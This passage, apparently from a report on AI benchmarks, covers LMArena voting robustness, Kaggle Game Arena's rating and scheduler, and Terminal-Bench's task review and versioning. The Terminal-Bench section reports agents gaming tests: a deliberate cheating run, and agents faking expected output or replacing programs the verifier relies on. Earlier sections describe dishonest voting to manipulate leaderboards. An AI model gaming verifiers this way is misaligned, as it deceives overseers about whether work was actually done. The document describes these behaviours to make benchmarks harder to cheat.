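| Arena retired 205 models but listed only 47 | It would mark retired models clearly | There is a public list of retired models |

The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models count as open. The low figure, 8.9% in the published paper, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

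LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the claim that Cohere was shut out. But Cohere had begun private testing only for this research, after learning that other companies did it, so companies had not used private testing equally even though the same rule applied to all of them.

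LMArena first promised to apply the "preliminary" label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The actual rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify a number of votes. Arena did not adopt the two strongest recommendations, a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example three. Readers still can't tell whether a new model's score was the best of two variants or 27.

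Retired models remain a problem even with a public list, because their old votes stay in the calculation while visitors' questions have changed. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would be underrated. Arena states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling, but reweighting can't supply votes on prompts that a model never received.

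### How few votes can change the order

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, they needed to remove only two. Both were losses by the second-placed model to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Losing to a much weaker model lowers a score more than an ordinary defeat because it is so unexpected.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes and the top two models were almost level. Removing 17 games from a set of 109,892 professional basketball games also changed the leader. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader of MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges. Their result is a good reason to treat two closely ranked models as tied.

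Dishonest votes are a more direct threat. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), it took about a hundred dishonest votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place and more than a thousand to raise it by 50 places. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes and found that many models could gain two or three places if fewer than 2% of the votes were dishonest, and some could gain 15 to 20 places if up to 10% were. Reaching the same percentages on a leaderboard with 9 million votes would require far more dishonest votes, but a new model with a few thousand votes is easier to move.

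Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the Borda count, which MTEB uses. When all pairs of models meet equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the models by total wins, as the Borda count does. Adding models can therefore reverse the order of two others, as adding Cedar did in the MTEB example.

Arena's safeguards make manipulation harder. Hiding the models' names stops voters from simply backing a favourite, and the identity filter removes battles in which voters ask the models who they are. The limit on repeated prompts reduces the influence of anyone who keeps asking the same question, and the check for abnormal voters excludes those whose choices look arbitrary. Researchers have also proposed requiring voters to log in and limiting how often they can vote.

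These measures work best against careless or clumsy voters. Fleisig and colleagues could often identify a model from the wording of an ordinary answer, without asking a question that the identity filter would catch. A manipulator who votes honestly most of the time would also be hard to distinguish from a normal visitor with strong tastes. Arena has not published how many votes its check for abnormal voters removes or how often the check is wrong, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

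## Kaggle Game Arena: one rating across ten games

In Kaggle Game Arena, models play games against each other and the rules of the game determine the winner, so the results do not depend on voters' honesty. Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched it in August 2025 with chess. By November 2026 it ranked 39 models on ten games and combined each model's results into a single rating.

Five of the ten are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Three are two-player games with hidden information: poker, a bargaining game, and Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones. In the other two, Word Association and the Coin Game, two copies of one model form a team against two copies of another.

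### Who can add games and models

Kaggle chooses both the games and the models. Google promised in its launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, that Kaggle would keep adding games, models and harnesses. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the first three games and explain that they tested only leading models from five companies so that they could run enough matches between each pair. The November 2026 ranking covers models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Neither *Game Arena* nor its successor paper describes a way for outsiders to submit a game or a model. People who want to add their own test have to use Kaggle's separate Community Benchmarks.

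Outsiders can still inspect the work because the game software, harness and prompts are public, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released complete match records.

This openness matters because Google owns Kaggle, as The Spectator's *llm chess* points out, and Google's Gemini models compete on the platform. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, nevertheless calls it "independent". Gemini models led the chess and Werewolf rankings in February 2026 and took the top two places in the combined ranking in November. OpenAI's models led in poker both times, so the games do not all favour Google, but Google's staff still choose the games and decide how much each one counts.

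### What the chess harness measures

On every turn, the chess prompt contains the current position in a compact notation, the full list of moves so far, the model's colour, and instructions to reason step by step and then play its strongest move. The list of moves is there partly because some early models had trouble reading the compact notation. Each pair of models plays up to 40 games, half with each colour.

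The prompt doesn't list the legal moves. If a model replies with an illegal or badly written move, the harness reports only that the move was not legal and prompts the model again. After four failed attempts on the same turn, the model loses. The grid-game software, by contrast, gave the reason for rejecting a move.

With retries, a model that occasionally proposes an illegal move forfeits few games. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being illegal. The chance of four failures in a row is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so over a typical 42 turns the model would forfeit about 6.5% of its games. With only one attempt per turn, it would forfeit nearly all of them. A model whose attempts are illegal half the time would forfeit 93% of its games even with four attempts per turn. In practice, a model that has misread the board is likely to misread it again, so attempts are not independent and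 retries help less than this calculation suggests.

Because models get no list of legal moves, the test measures both how well they keep track of the board and how well they choose moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, probably because models have memorised common openings and lose track of the board once the position becomes unfamiliar. A typical mistake was to leave the king in check.

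Giving models a list of legal moves would probably help the weaker ones most, and it would make the rating a purer measure of strategy. The current rule is reasonable too, since a chess player should know how the pieces move. But a loss by forfeit counts the same as a loss by checkmate, so readers can't tell from the rating alone whether a model is weak at following the rules or at strategy.

When the models could choose their own openings, they all tended to play the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test that starts from 20 popular openings. Only the top two models changed places, which is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on skill in one opening.

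### What the poker harness measures

Poker needs much more protection against luck. The models play two-player Texas Hold'em in matches of 100 hands, and both start each hand with the same number of chips. The harness then deals the same 100 hands again with the seats and cards swapped. If Alder wins 40 chips with the better cards, and Birch wins 30 when it gets those cards, Alder is 10 chips ahead and most of the luck has cancelled out. Some luck remains because the two models may play the repeated hands differently and reach different situations.

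Even with this method, one match means little. In the September paper, each pair played 20,000 hands, which is 10,000 deals played twice.

Three other choices affect what the game measures:

- The models see the whole history of the match, including both players' private cards after every hand. At a real table, players who fold can keep their cards secret. The harness therefore tests whether a model can adapt to its opponent, but gives it far more information to work with.
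- The prompt, written with advice from professional players, tells models to follow a theoretically balanced strategy and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. This gives every model the same aim, but it no longer tests whether a model would find that approach unaided.
- A model that makes an illegal move gets one retry. If that fails too, the software checks for it, or folds if there is a bet to answer. A mistake costs at most one hand, whereas in chess it can cost the game.

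The choice of score also affects the ranking. The September paper ranked poker players by chips won, and Grok 4 came third of ten with 27 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). But its total came from large wins over weak players, and it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. The combined rating counts only who won each match, not by how much.

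### How ten games become one rating

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, explain how Kaggle produces the combined ranking, which it calls the Unified Leaderboard:

1. Each match becomes one record that names the two models and the game, with a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss. A hundred hands of poker make one record, as does one game of chess.
2. Each record in game g gets a weight of 1/N_g, where N_g is the total number of records for that game. The weights for each game therefore add up to 1.
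3. Software fits a single Bradley–Terry model, the method Arena uses for votes, to the records from all ten games. Each model gets one strength on the Elo scale, whatever the game.
4. To estimate the uncertainty, the software draws a new random sample of matches from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the model again. It does this 500 times.

Without the weights in step 2, the games with the most matches would dominate. Suppose Alder and Birch play 100 matches of chess and 1,000 of poker:

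| | Alder's wins | Birch's wins | Alder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Poker | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| Both, unweighted | 530 | 570 | 48.2% |
| Both, weighted by 1/N_g | 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25 | 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75 | 62.5% |

Birch leads by 13 points in the unweighted fit because poker has ten times as many matches. In the weighted fit, Alder leads by 89 points.

The real volumes are less extreme. With 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess games, one chess game counts about 3.4 times as much as one poker match. When Plomecka and colleagues removed the weights, 20 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved more than five places.

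### Deciding which matches to play

At launch, Google planned over a hundred chess games between every pair of models. This is simple but wasteful, because after a model has beaten a much weaker opponent many times, another win adds almost no information. Kaggle now uses a scheduler, a program that assigns more matches to pairs of models whose order is still uncertain.

The maintainers set a target number of matches, T, for each pair of models in each seating order. T is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker. A pair can therefore play up to 40 games of chess or 200 matches of poker. Plomecka and colleagues describe these targets as practical settings that they did not derive from a statistical calculation.

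About every four minutes, the scheduler goes through each game separately. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to that game's finished matches and calculates its confidence q in the order of each pair:

q = Φ(|d| / √V)

Here d is the gap between the two estimated strengths, V is the variance of that gap, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which TrueSkill also uses. Two models with equal estimates have a q of 0.5, and a gap of two standard errors gives a q of about 0.98.

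The scheduler then reduces the target to T(1 − x³), rounded down, where x = 20(q − 0.95). If q is below 0.95, x is 0 and the target stays at T. For T = 100 and q = 0.98, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, which leaves 78 matches. The scheduler requests 18 more if the pair has already played 60, and none if the pair has played 78 or more.

| Confidence q | Matches if T = 100 | Matches if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
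| 0.95 or less | 100 | 20 |
| 0.96 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.97 | 93 | 18 |
| 0.98 | 78 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 48 | 9 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Cubing x keeps the cuts to the target small until the pair's order is nearly certain. Matches already under way count towards the target, so the scheduler doesn't request them twice. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises and the pair can start playing again.

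The order of two models can also be clear after few direct matches. If Alder usually beats Cedar and Cedar usually beats Birch, the fit gives Alder a lead over Birch. A larger pool contains more of these indirect comparisons. In simulations, the scheduler cut the number of matches by 62% with 10 models and by 76% with 50.

Checking the results so often risks stopping during a lucky streak. This appeared to be rare in the simulations, where the scheduler correctly ordered 99.87% of the pairs with a confidence above 0.95. However, the simulated results came from the same kind of Bradley–Terry model that the scheduler fits, which makes this a fairly easy test.

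### How much the scheduler saved

By 11 November 2026 the models had played 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed for every scheduled pair to play the maximum. At the companies' listed prices, this cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million, nearly three-quarters of which was for poker. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 96% of their maximum on average, while those at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

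The percentage depends on a maximum that the maintainers chose. If they had set it at 20 chess games per pair instead of 40, the same scheduler would have had fewer games to save.

The scheduler also overcounted results in the two team games. It compared each player on one team with each player on the other, so a single match between two teams of two became four identical records. This makes the standard error look about half as large as it is. A gap of one standard error then looks like two, which raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. As a result, the scheduler stopped scheduling matches between some pairs too early.

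In simulations of Word Association, the overcounting raised the share of pairs in the wrong order from 0.26% to 1.68% among pairs whose order the scheduler was at least 95% confident about. The combined rating counts each team match only once, so the duplicates did not affect it directly.

The scheduler saved 61.9% in the eight other games, which the fault did not affect. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its maximum, the total saving would have been 53.3%. The fault therefore doesn't undermine the case for the scheduler, although Plomecka and colleagues have not rerun the team games with the correct count.

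A better test is whether the scheduler produces the right ranking. Plomecka and colleagues had records of a chess tournament from an earlier stage of the project, in which 18 models played 6,120 games, 40 for every pair. They ran the scheduler on these records, giving it a recorded result whenever it requested a game. They repeated this 200 times with the results in different orders, and compared the scheduler with dividing the same number of games equally among the pairs.

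| | Scheduler | Equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Games used, on average | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Runs with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error in a rating | 36 points | 34 points |

The scheduler put almost every pair of models in the right order using less than a quarter of the tournament's games. Dividing the games equally took about 60% of them to match that result. But the scheduler was no better at estimating the size of the gaps between models, because it schedules few games between unequal opponents.

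The scheduler also placed the tournament's second-ranked model first in 77.5% of the runs. The full tournament had separated the top two by only 7 points, far less than its own uncertainty, so this reversal is hardly a mistake. Only chess has been checked this way. The scheduler may do worse in noisier games such as Bargaining, where there is no complete set of real results to test it against.

### From 23 models to 39

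The first combined ranking had 23 models, and sixteen more were added later in six groups. The scheduler assigned each new model the full target number of matches against every available opponent until its results made the outcome of some pairings clear. The new models played 81,636 matches, about 63% fewer than the maximum.

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero point, so the two rankings needed a common one. The first ranking set the score of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to zero. This works for a single table but fails when the weakest model changes.

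Plomecka and colleagues instead took the 15 models whose set-up had stayed the same and held their mean rating at its original value, 165.5. GPT-5.2 had 164 points in the first ranking and 177 in the second. If the new weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, had been set to zero, GPT-5.2 would have dropped to 99 points and seemed to get much worse. Arena fixed its scale with one old model, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses two. A group of 15 is safer because an unusual result for one model has little effect on the mean.

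The other eight models from the first ranking had to play again because Kaggle had changed their harness. Kaggle treated them as new entries and replaced their old matches with 34,725 new ones. All eight gained:

| Model | First ranking | After the harness change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 147 | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 178 | 81 |
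| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 100 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144 | 201 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 122 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161 | 201 | 40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60 | 81 | 21 |

The average gain was 66 points, more than Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead at the top of the November ranking. Some of the gain may come from the new opponents, but the harness is the most likely cause of such a consistent rise. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain what changed or why the other 15 models did not need the new version. Kaggle was right to rerun the eight models instead of mixing their old and new results, but anyone quoting the first ranking would have seriously underestimated several of them.

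The 15 unchanged models stayed in almost the same order. Of their 105 pairs, 2 changed order, and no model moved more than one place. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings as 1 minus twice the share of pairs that changed order, was 0.962. With the eight replayed models included, τ fell to 0.731, and one model moved eight places.

The two rankings share most of their evidence about these 15 models, so the figure of 0.962 mainly shows that adding 16 new models barely changed their order. The 28,573 matches the 15 had already played against one another stayed in the calculation, and they played only 2,081 new ones.

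The ratings moved more than the order did. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 points to 284, although neither the model nor its harness changed. The two 95% confidence intervals, 302–319 and 277–290, don't overlap. Those intervals account only for chance in individual matches, and the drop probably reflects the arrival of new opponents. Ratings from successive rankings are therefore only roughly comparable, even for an unchanged model.

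### Does one strength fit all ten games?

A model's chance against a given opponent can vary widely between games, so a single rating per model is not enough to predict it. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined ranking with 424 points and comes first in six of the games, but it is last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is much weaker overall, with 104 points. The percentages are calculated from the published ratings.

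| Rating used | Carbon's chance of beating Luna |
|---|---|
| Combined | 86% |
| Chess | 99.6% |
| Bargaining | 72% |
| Dots and Boxes | 48% |

Plomecka and colleagues don't explain the result in Dots and Boxes. In that game, Carbon used more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model, so it may have run into a technical limit instead of playing badly. Either way, 86% is a poor prediction for all three games.

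Models with nearly equal ratings can also be strong at different games. In the first ranking, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus won 54 matches against Sol, drew one and lost 13. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

Because one number can't fit such results, a model's rating also depends on which opponents it plays most. Plomecka and colleagues showed this in a simulation by removing each model in turn and adding it back with its strength in each game unchanged. The top three models' ratings came back 61 to 71 points lower. The simulated scheduler had given them fewer matches against much weaker opponents than the real one had, which pulled their ratings towards the middle. Since all three fell by similar amounts, the effect casts more doubt on the size of the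 gaps between ratings than on the order of the models. Arena reduces a similar problem by giving less weight to pairs that meet often, but Kaggle's weights correct only for the number of matches in each game.

### Does equal weight give every game equal influence?

Some games separate models much more than others. Chess ratings run from 0 to 1,648, while Bargaining ratings run from 0 to 317. A game with lopsided results affects the ranking more than a close one, even when both have the same total weight. For example, if Alder wins 90% of its chess games against Birch and 40% of its bargaining matches, and the two games have equal weight, its weighted share is 65%, so the chess result outweighs the bargaining one.

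The choice of games also affects the rating. Half of them are board games without hidden information, so that type gets half the total weight. As in BIG-bench, adding another similar game would increase that type's share.

Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, including equal weight for each category of game, equal weight for each pair of models, and a Borda-style average of each model's rank in every game. Each method changed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and no model moved more than five places. The same three models stayed at the top every time. Removing any one game also left the top four unchanged.

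The ranking is therefore fairly secure at the top but not in the middle, where many neighbouring models are only a few points apart. Across the whole table, only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs are clearly separated after allowing for sampling noise.

Missing games add another uncertainty. The poker results, last updated on 8 October, cover only 28 of the 39 models. The top three, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, have no poker results, so their ratings are based on only nine games. When Plomecka and colleagues compared the full ranking with one limited to the 26 models that had played all ten games, no model moved more than two places. This is reassuring about those 26 models, but it doesn't show how the top three would do at poker.

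The maintainers also publish a profile of six skills for each model, to show differences that the single rating doesn't show. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate from 0 to 5 how much each game requires skills such as planning, spatial reasoning and language. A model's score for a skill depends on its results in all its games, with more weight on games that require that skill more.

These profiles need as much caution as TextArena's "soft skills". Only three of the researchers knew the Coin Game or Lines of Action well enough to rate them. Word Association makes up about 69% of the total weight for language, so a high language score mostly reflects skill at that one game. The separate ranking for each game is a better guide to a particular ability, since it doesn't depend on the researchers' ratings or on the assumption that a model has a single strength across all games.

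## Terminal-Bench: reviewing, repairing and versioning a shared task set

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit organisation, lead the project, and outsiders write most of the tasks. The project team also develops Harbor, the open-source harness that runs the agents and stores their results. Changing a harness can require new runs, as when Kaggle had to replay the games of eight models. Terminal-Bench has a version-numbering rule for deciding which changes require them.

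Snorkel AI, a data company that has contributed tasks, lists these releases:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder and more carefully checked tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A new, harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others repaired, new limits |

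The latest version in use is 4.1. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed scores for it beside those for 4.0.

### What a task contains

Each task has four parts. The instruction states the goal in plain language. The container is an isolated environment, with its own files and programs, where the agent works. The reference solution is a script, written by the contributor, that completes the task. The verifier is a set of tests that check the result.

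*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a guideline by one of the project's reviewers, gives the example of a task whose instruction, a few short paragraphs long, is to install Windows XP on a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The agent has to build an installation disc that answers every set-up question in advance, because a single unanswered question stops the installation.

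The verifier looks for 12 specific Windows files on the virtual disk. It also takes a screenshot, which must be at least 85% similar to a reference picture of the login screen, and searches for an account picture that exists only if the set-up scripts ran. The agent can use any method that passes these checks. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, which was too slow for version 1.0, so the task never entered the official set.

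### From proposal to accepted task

In its call for contributions to version 3.0, Terminal-Bench asked for tasks that someone would be paid to do, each with a verifier that passes only correct solutions. The goal was 100 tasks, of which the best models could solve at most 30%. The first release of version 3.0 had 74 tasks and a top score of 34.4%.

A contributor first posts an idea for a task, which a language model and a human reviewer assess. This saves people from building tasks that the maintainers would reject. The project's rubric rules out most problems that an average undergraduate could solve within a few days. Bercovich recalls that reviewers turned down the first several proposals.

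If the idea is approved, the contributor builds the task and opens a pull request. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026), an account by contributors at Scale AI, reports that automated checks come before any human review of the finished task. The table matches each step Terminal-Bench describes to the faults it is best placed to catch. Most of the faults are from Bercovich's guideline.

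| Step | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|
| Review of the proposal | The work is too easy or unrealistic, or no program could check it |
| Static checks, which inspect the files without running an agent | Parts are missing or badly formed |
| An AI agent judges the task | The instruction and the tests disagree |
| The reference solution runs | The container is broken, or the verifier rejects a correct result |
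| A normal agent tries the task | The task is too easy, or agents fail for unfair reasons |
| An agent told to cheat tries it | The verifier passes work that doesn't solve the problem |
| A reviewer and a senior reviewer read everything | The solution relies on hidden knowledge, or the tests demand one particular method |

A task can depend on hidden knowledge even if its reference solution passes. Suppose a contributor plants spelling mistakes in a set of invoices and writes a matching rule that happens to catch all of them. The reference solution passes, but an agent with an equally sensible rule might miss one and fail. Bercovich therefore checks whether the solution investigates the problem before fixing it, as an agent would have to.

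Tests can also be too narrow. One draft checked that the agent had installed Pandas, a data-analysis library, although the instruction never mentioned it. Another, about file permissions, tested whether the right people could perform the right operations, but it also inspected the permission settings directly, which could reject settings that worked.

The normal agent may fail because of its own limits or because the task is flawed. Bercovich recommends running five attempts and reading the logs to see what the failures have in common. GPT-5, for instance, once got stuck in a text editor that it had opened but couldn't operate, which is a real weakness. If it had failed because the instruction left out a file name, the contributor would have been at fault. Romero Calvo and colleagues report that a task stays only if agents fail it because they lack the ability to complete it.

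Terminal-Bench's filter includes a check on why agents fail a task, which makes it better than the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, where questions that models could answer were rejected with no such check on the rest. Both filters still favour tasks that the tested systems fail, so Terminal-Bench puts the agents used in its trial runs at a disadvantage.

For the cheating run, the harness prompts an agent to pass the tests by any means. Bercovich automated this run for all proposed tasks, which led to an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents. Agents could cheat on more than 15% of the audited tasks. Some faked the expected output, while others replaced programs that the verifier relied on. A failed attempt to cheat is weaker evidence about a task than a successful one, because a more capable agent may find a loophole later.

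The rubric allows a language model as the verifier only in rare cases, and only if the contributor can show that the model practically never makes a mistake. For example, the contributor can show that several different models always reach the same verdict. This standard is demanding, but meeting it doesn't quite prove that the verifier is reliable, because different models can make the same mistake.

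### Why the verifier has its own container

Bercovich describes a harness that copied the tests into the agent's container just before running them. The agent could not see the tests while it worked, but it could still tamper with the programs that the tests would use, for example by replacing a standard tool with a fake that always reports success.

In version 3.0, the harness saves the files the agent produced and copies them into a fresh container, where the verifier runs. The agent never has access to that container. This stops many kinds of tampering, but it can't stop an agent from copying the right answer from a website.

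The saved files range from source code and mathematical proofs to database snapshots and complete virtual machines. If the maintainers discover that a verifier was too strict, they can also regrade past attempts by running the corrected verifier on these files, without paying for new attempts. Hugging Face did the same with stored answers when it repaired its MATH scorer. But the maintainers can't tell from saved files what an agent would have done with a clearer instruction or more time.

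### What went wrong in version 2.0

Tasks can also break after passing review. Merrill and Shaw (2025) describe a task in version 1.0 in which agents had to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated visitors, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

The maintainers removed that task from version 2.0, but the new set had similar problems. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repairs. In nine, something outside the container had changed since the release. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, one required a PostgreSQL query, but its verifier checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

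Users had reported many of the faults, and work by the Chinese AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. After the repairs, every task had at least one agent that could solve it.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on version 2.0 and the repaired version, 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Anyone who compared a score on 2.0 with one on 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of the repairs for a large improvement in the model.

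### A version number that says what to rerun

Terminal-Bench introduced a stricter numbering rule with version 4.0. A full version number has three parts, as in 4.0.0, and the part that changes depends on what the maintainers altered:

- The first number changes if the agents' work might have turned out differently. This covers new tasks, new instructions, and changes to the data, tools, time or memory. The agents must run again.
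- The middle number changes if only a verifier is different. The maintainers regrade the stored outputs.
- The last number changes for repairs that don't affect results, such as corrected documentation or a more reliable reference solution. Earlier results stand.

Suppose a benchmark at version 1.0.0 has ten tasks, and the invented models Alder and Birch attempt each task five times. The table shows three repairs, each applied separately to the original benchmark.

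| Repair to one task | New version | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0.0 | 30/50 = 60% | 28/50 = 56% |
| The reference solution now waits for a slow server | 1.0.1 | 60% | 56% |
| The verifier now accepts a file that ends with a blank line | 1.1.0 | 31/50 = 62% | 33/50 = 66% |
| The instruction now says that the answer must be in kilometres | 2.0.0 | Five new attempts | Five new attempts |

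In the third row, the old verifier had rejected one correct file from Alder and five from Birch. Regrading the files puts Birch in the lead without rerunning either model. In the last row, the old files don't show which unit a model would have used if the instruction had named one, so both models need a new run on that task but can keep their results on the other nine.

Developers need to run only new or significantly changed tasks to update an entry (Shaw 2026, *Terminal-Bench 3.0*), which can save a lot of money. They save nothing when a change affects every task, as the new time limit in 4.0 did. If a company has withdrawn a model, that model's entry can't be updated to a version with a new first number.

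The rule lets earlier results stand when the maintainers pin a piece of outside software to one version. This is doubtful because it is safe only if the earlier agents used that same version, and the nine tasks that broke in 2.0 show how easily such software changes.

The maintainers acknowledge that the version numbers may confuse people at first. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, so under the new rule it would have needed a new first number. Version 4.0 sounds like an entirely new benchmark but is mostly 3.0 with repairs.

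By the same rule, 4.1 should have the same tasks as 4.0 but different verifiers. The scores are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% on 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1, and Snorkel AI reports 63.9% for Sonnet 5.5 on 4.1, up from 61.8%. Corrected verifiers would produce small gains like these if they accepted some solutions that the old ones had rejected.

### What happens when solved tasks disappear

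Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were saturated, two led models to refuse, two had solutions on the public internet, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A task counted as saturated if every model in the latest generation of every family, including the small ones, solved it in all five attempts.

Removing a saturated task lowers every model's score. Sonnet 5 scored 14.6% on version 3.0, or about 10.8 of the 74 tasks. If the maintainers had removed only the two saturated tasks, it would have scored 8.8 of 72, or 12.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have dropped from 34.4% to 32.6%. The order stays the same and the gap grows slightly, so the change makes the benchmark a little better at separating models.

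Over many releases, the effect on scores can be much larger. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and its successor solves 75. The maintainers then drop 30 tasks that both models solve and add 30 that neither can. The successor now scores 45%, so a reader who compares this with the older model's published 60% would conclude that the successor is worse. The older model would score 30% on the new set, so the successor still leads by 15 points.

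Scores from successive versions therefore can't be used to measure how fast agents are improving. One solution is to keep running new models on an old version, at extra cost. Another is to link the versions through the tasks they share, as in item response theory. This link would be inexact between 3.0 and 4.0, because even the tasks that needed no repair got a new time limit. Removed tasks also can't be used to detect when a later model fails at something all its predecessors could do.

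Removing tasks that models refuse is harder to justify than removing tasks that every model solves. Excluding refusals makes the score a purer measure of ability, but a person who needs the work done would want to know about them.

### Memory, time and noise

In February 2026, after noticing that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, Anthropic published an experiment in which changing only the computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. The new limits in 4.0 follow that experiment's method.

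The mismatch came from how the two setups enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The service that hosted the official runs tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then tested six settings, from this strict one to no ceiling. With a ceiling of three times the recommended amount, crashes fell from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway, so the score did not change by more than chance would explain.

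Above the threefold ceiling, extra memory began to make the tasks easier. Removing the ceiling cut crashes by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory, so the ceiling determines which approach works.

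Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling, and setting them close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

For version 4.0, Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources. The maintainers then chose resource settings generous enough not to affect the results. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

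Time limits can matter even more than memory. When Buchanan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's own agent, Codex, with the benchmark team's simpler one, Terminus 2, the same OpenAI model's accuracy on version 2.1 fell by as much as 29.9 percentage points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so Terminus 2 was slower rather than less capable. This strongly supports setting generous time limits when the aim is to measure ability.

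The drawback is that an agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes. Published costs and token counts only partly make up for this. Long runs are also expensive. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Opus 5, and Snorkel AI lists the cost as $9,600. Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time limit or the output length limit. The maintainers had left off a setting that allows longer outputs, which may partly explain its low score.

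### Sending in a leaderboard entry

A developer who wants to enter an agent runs a standard Harbor command that names the version of the tasks, the agent and the model. Terminal-Bench's example command makes five attempts at each task. Uploaded results are private by default, and the developer submits an entry through the project's GitHub repository.

Entries on one leaderboard must use the same tasks and the same limits. The agent and the model may vary, but the leaderboard names both and gives each combination its own row. Epoch AI points out that some agents also change the model's reasoning effort during a run, in ways that an outside evaluator can neither see nor correct. A row's result should therefore be credited to the whole combination rather than to the model alone.

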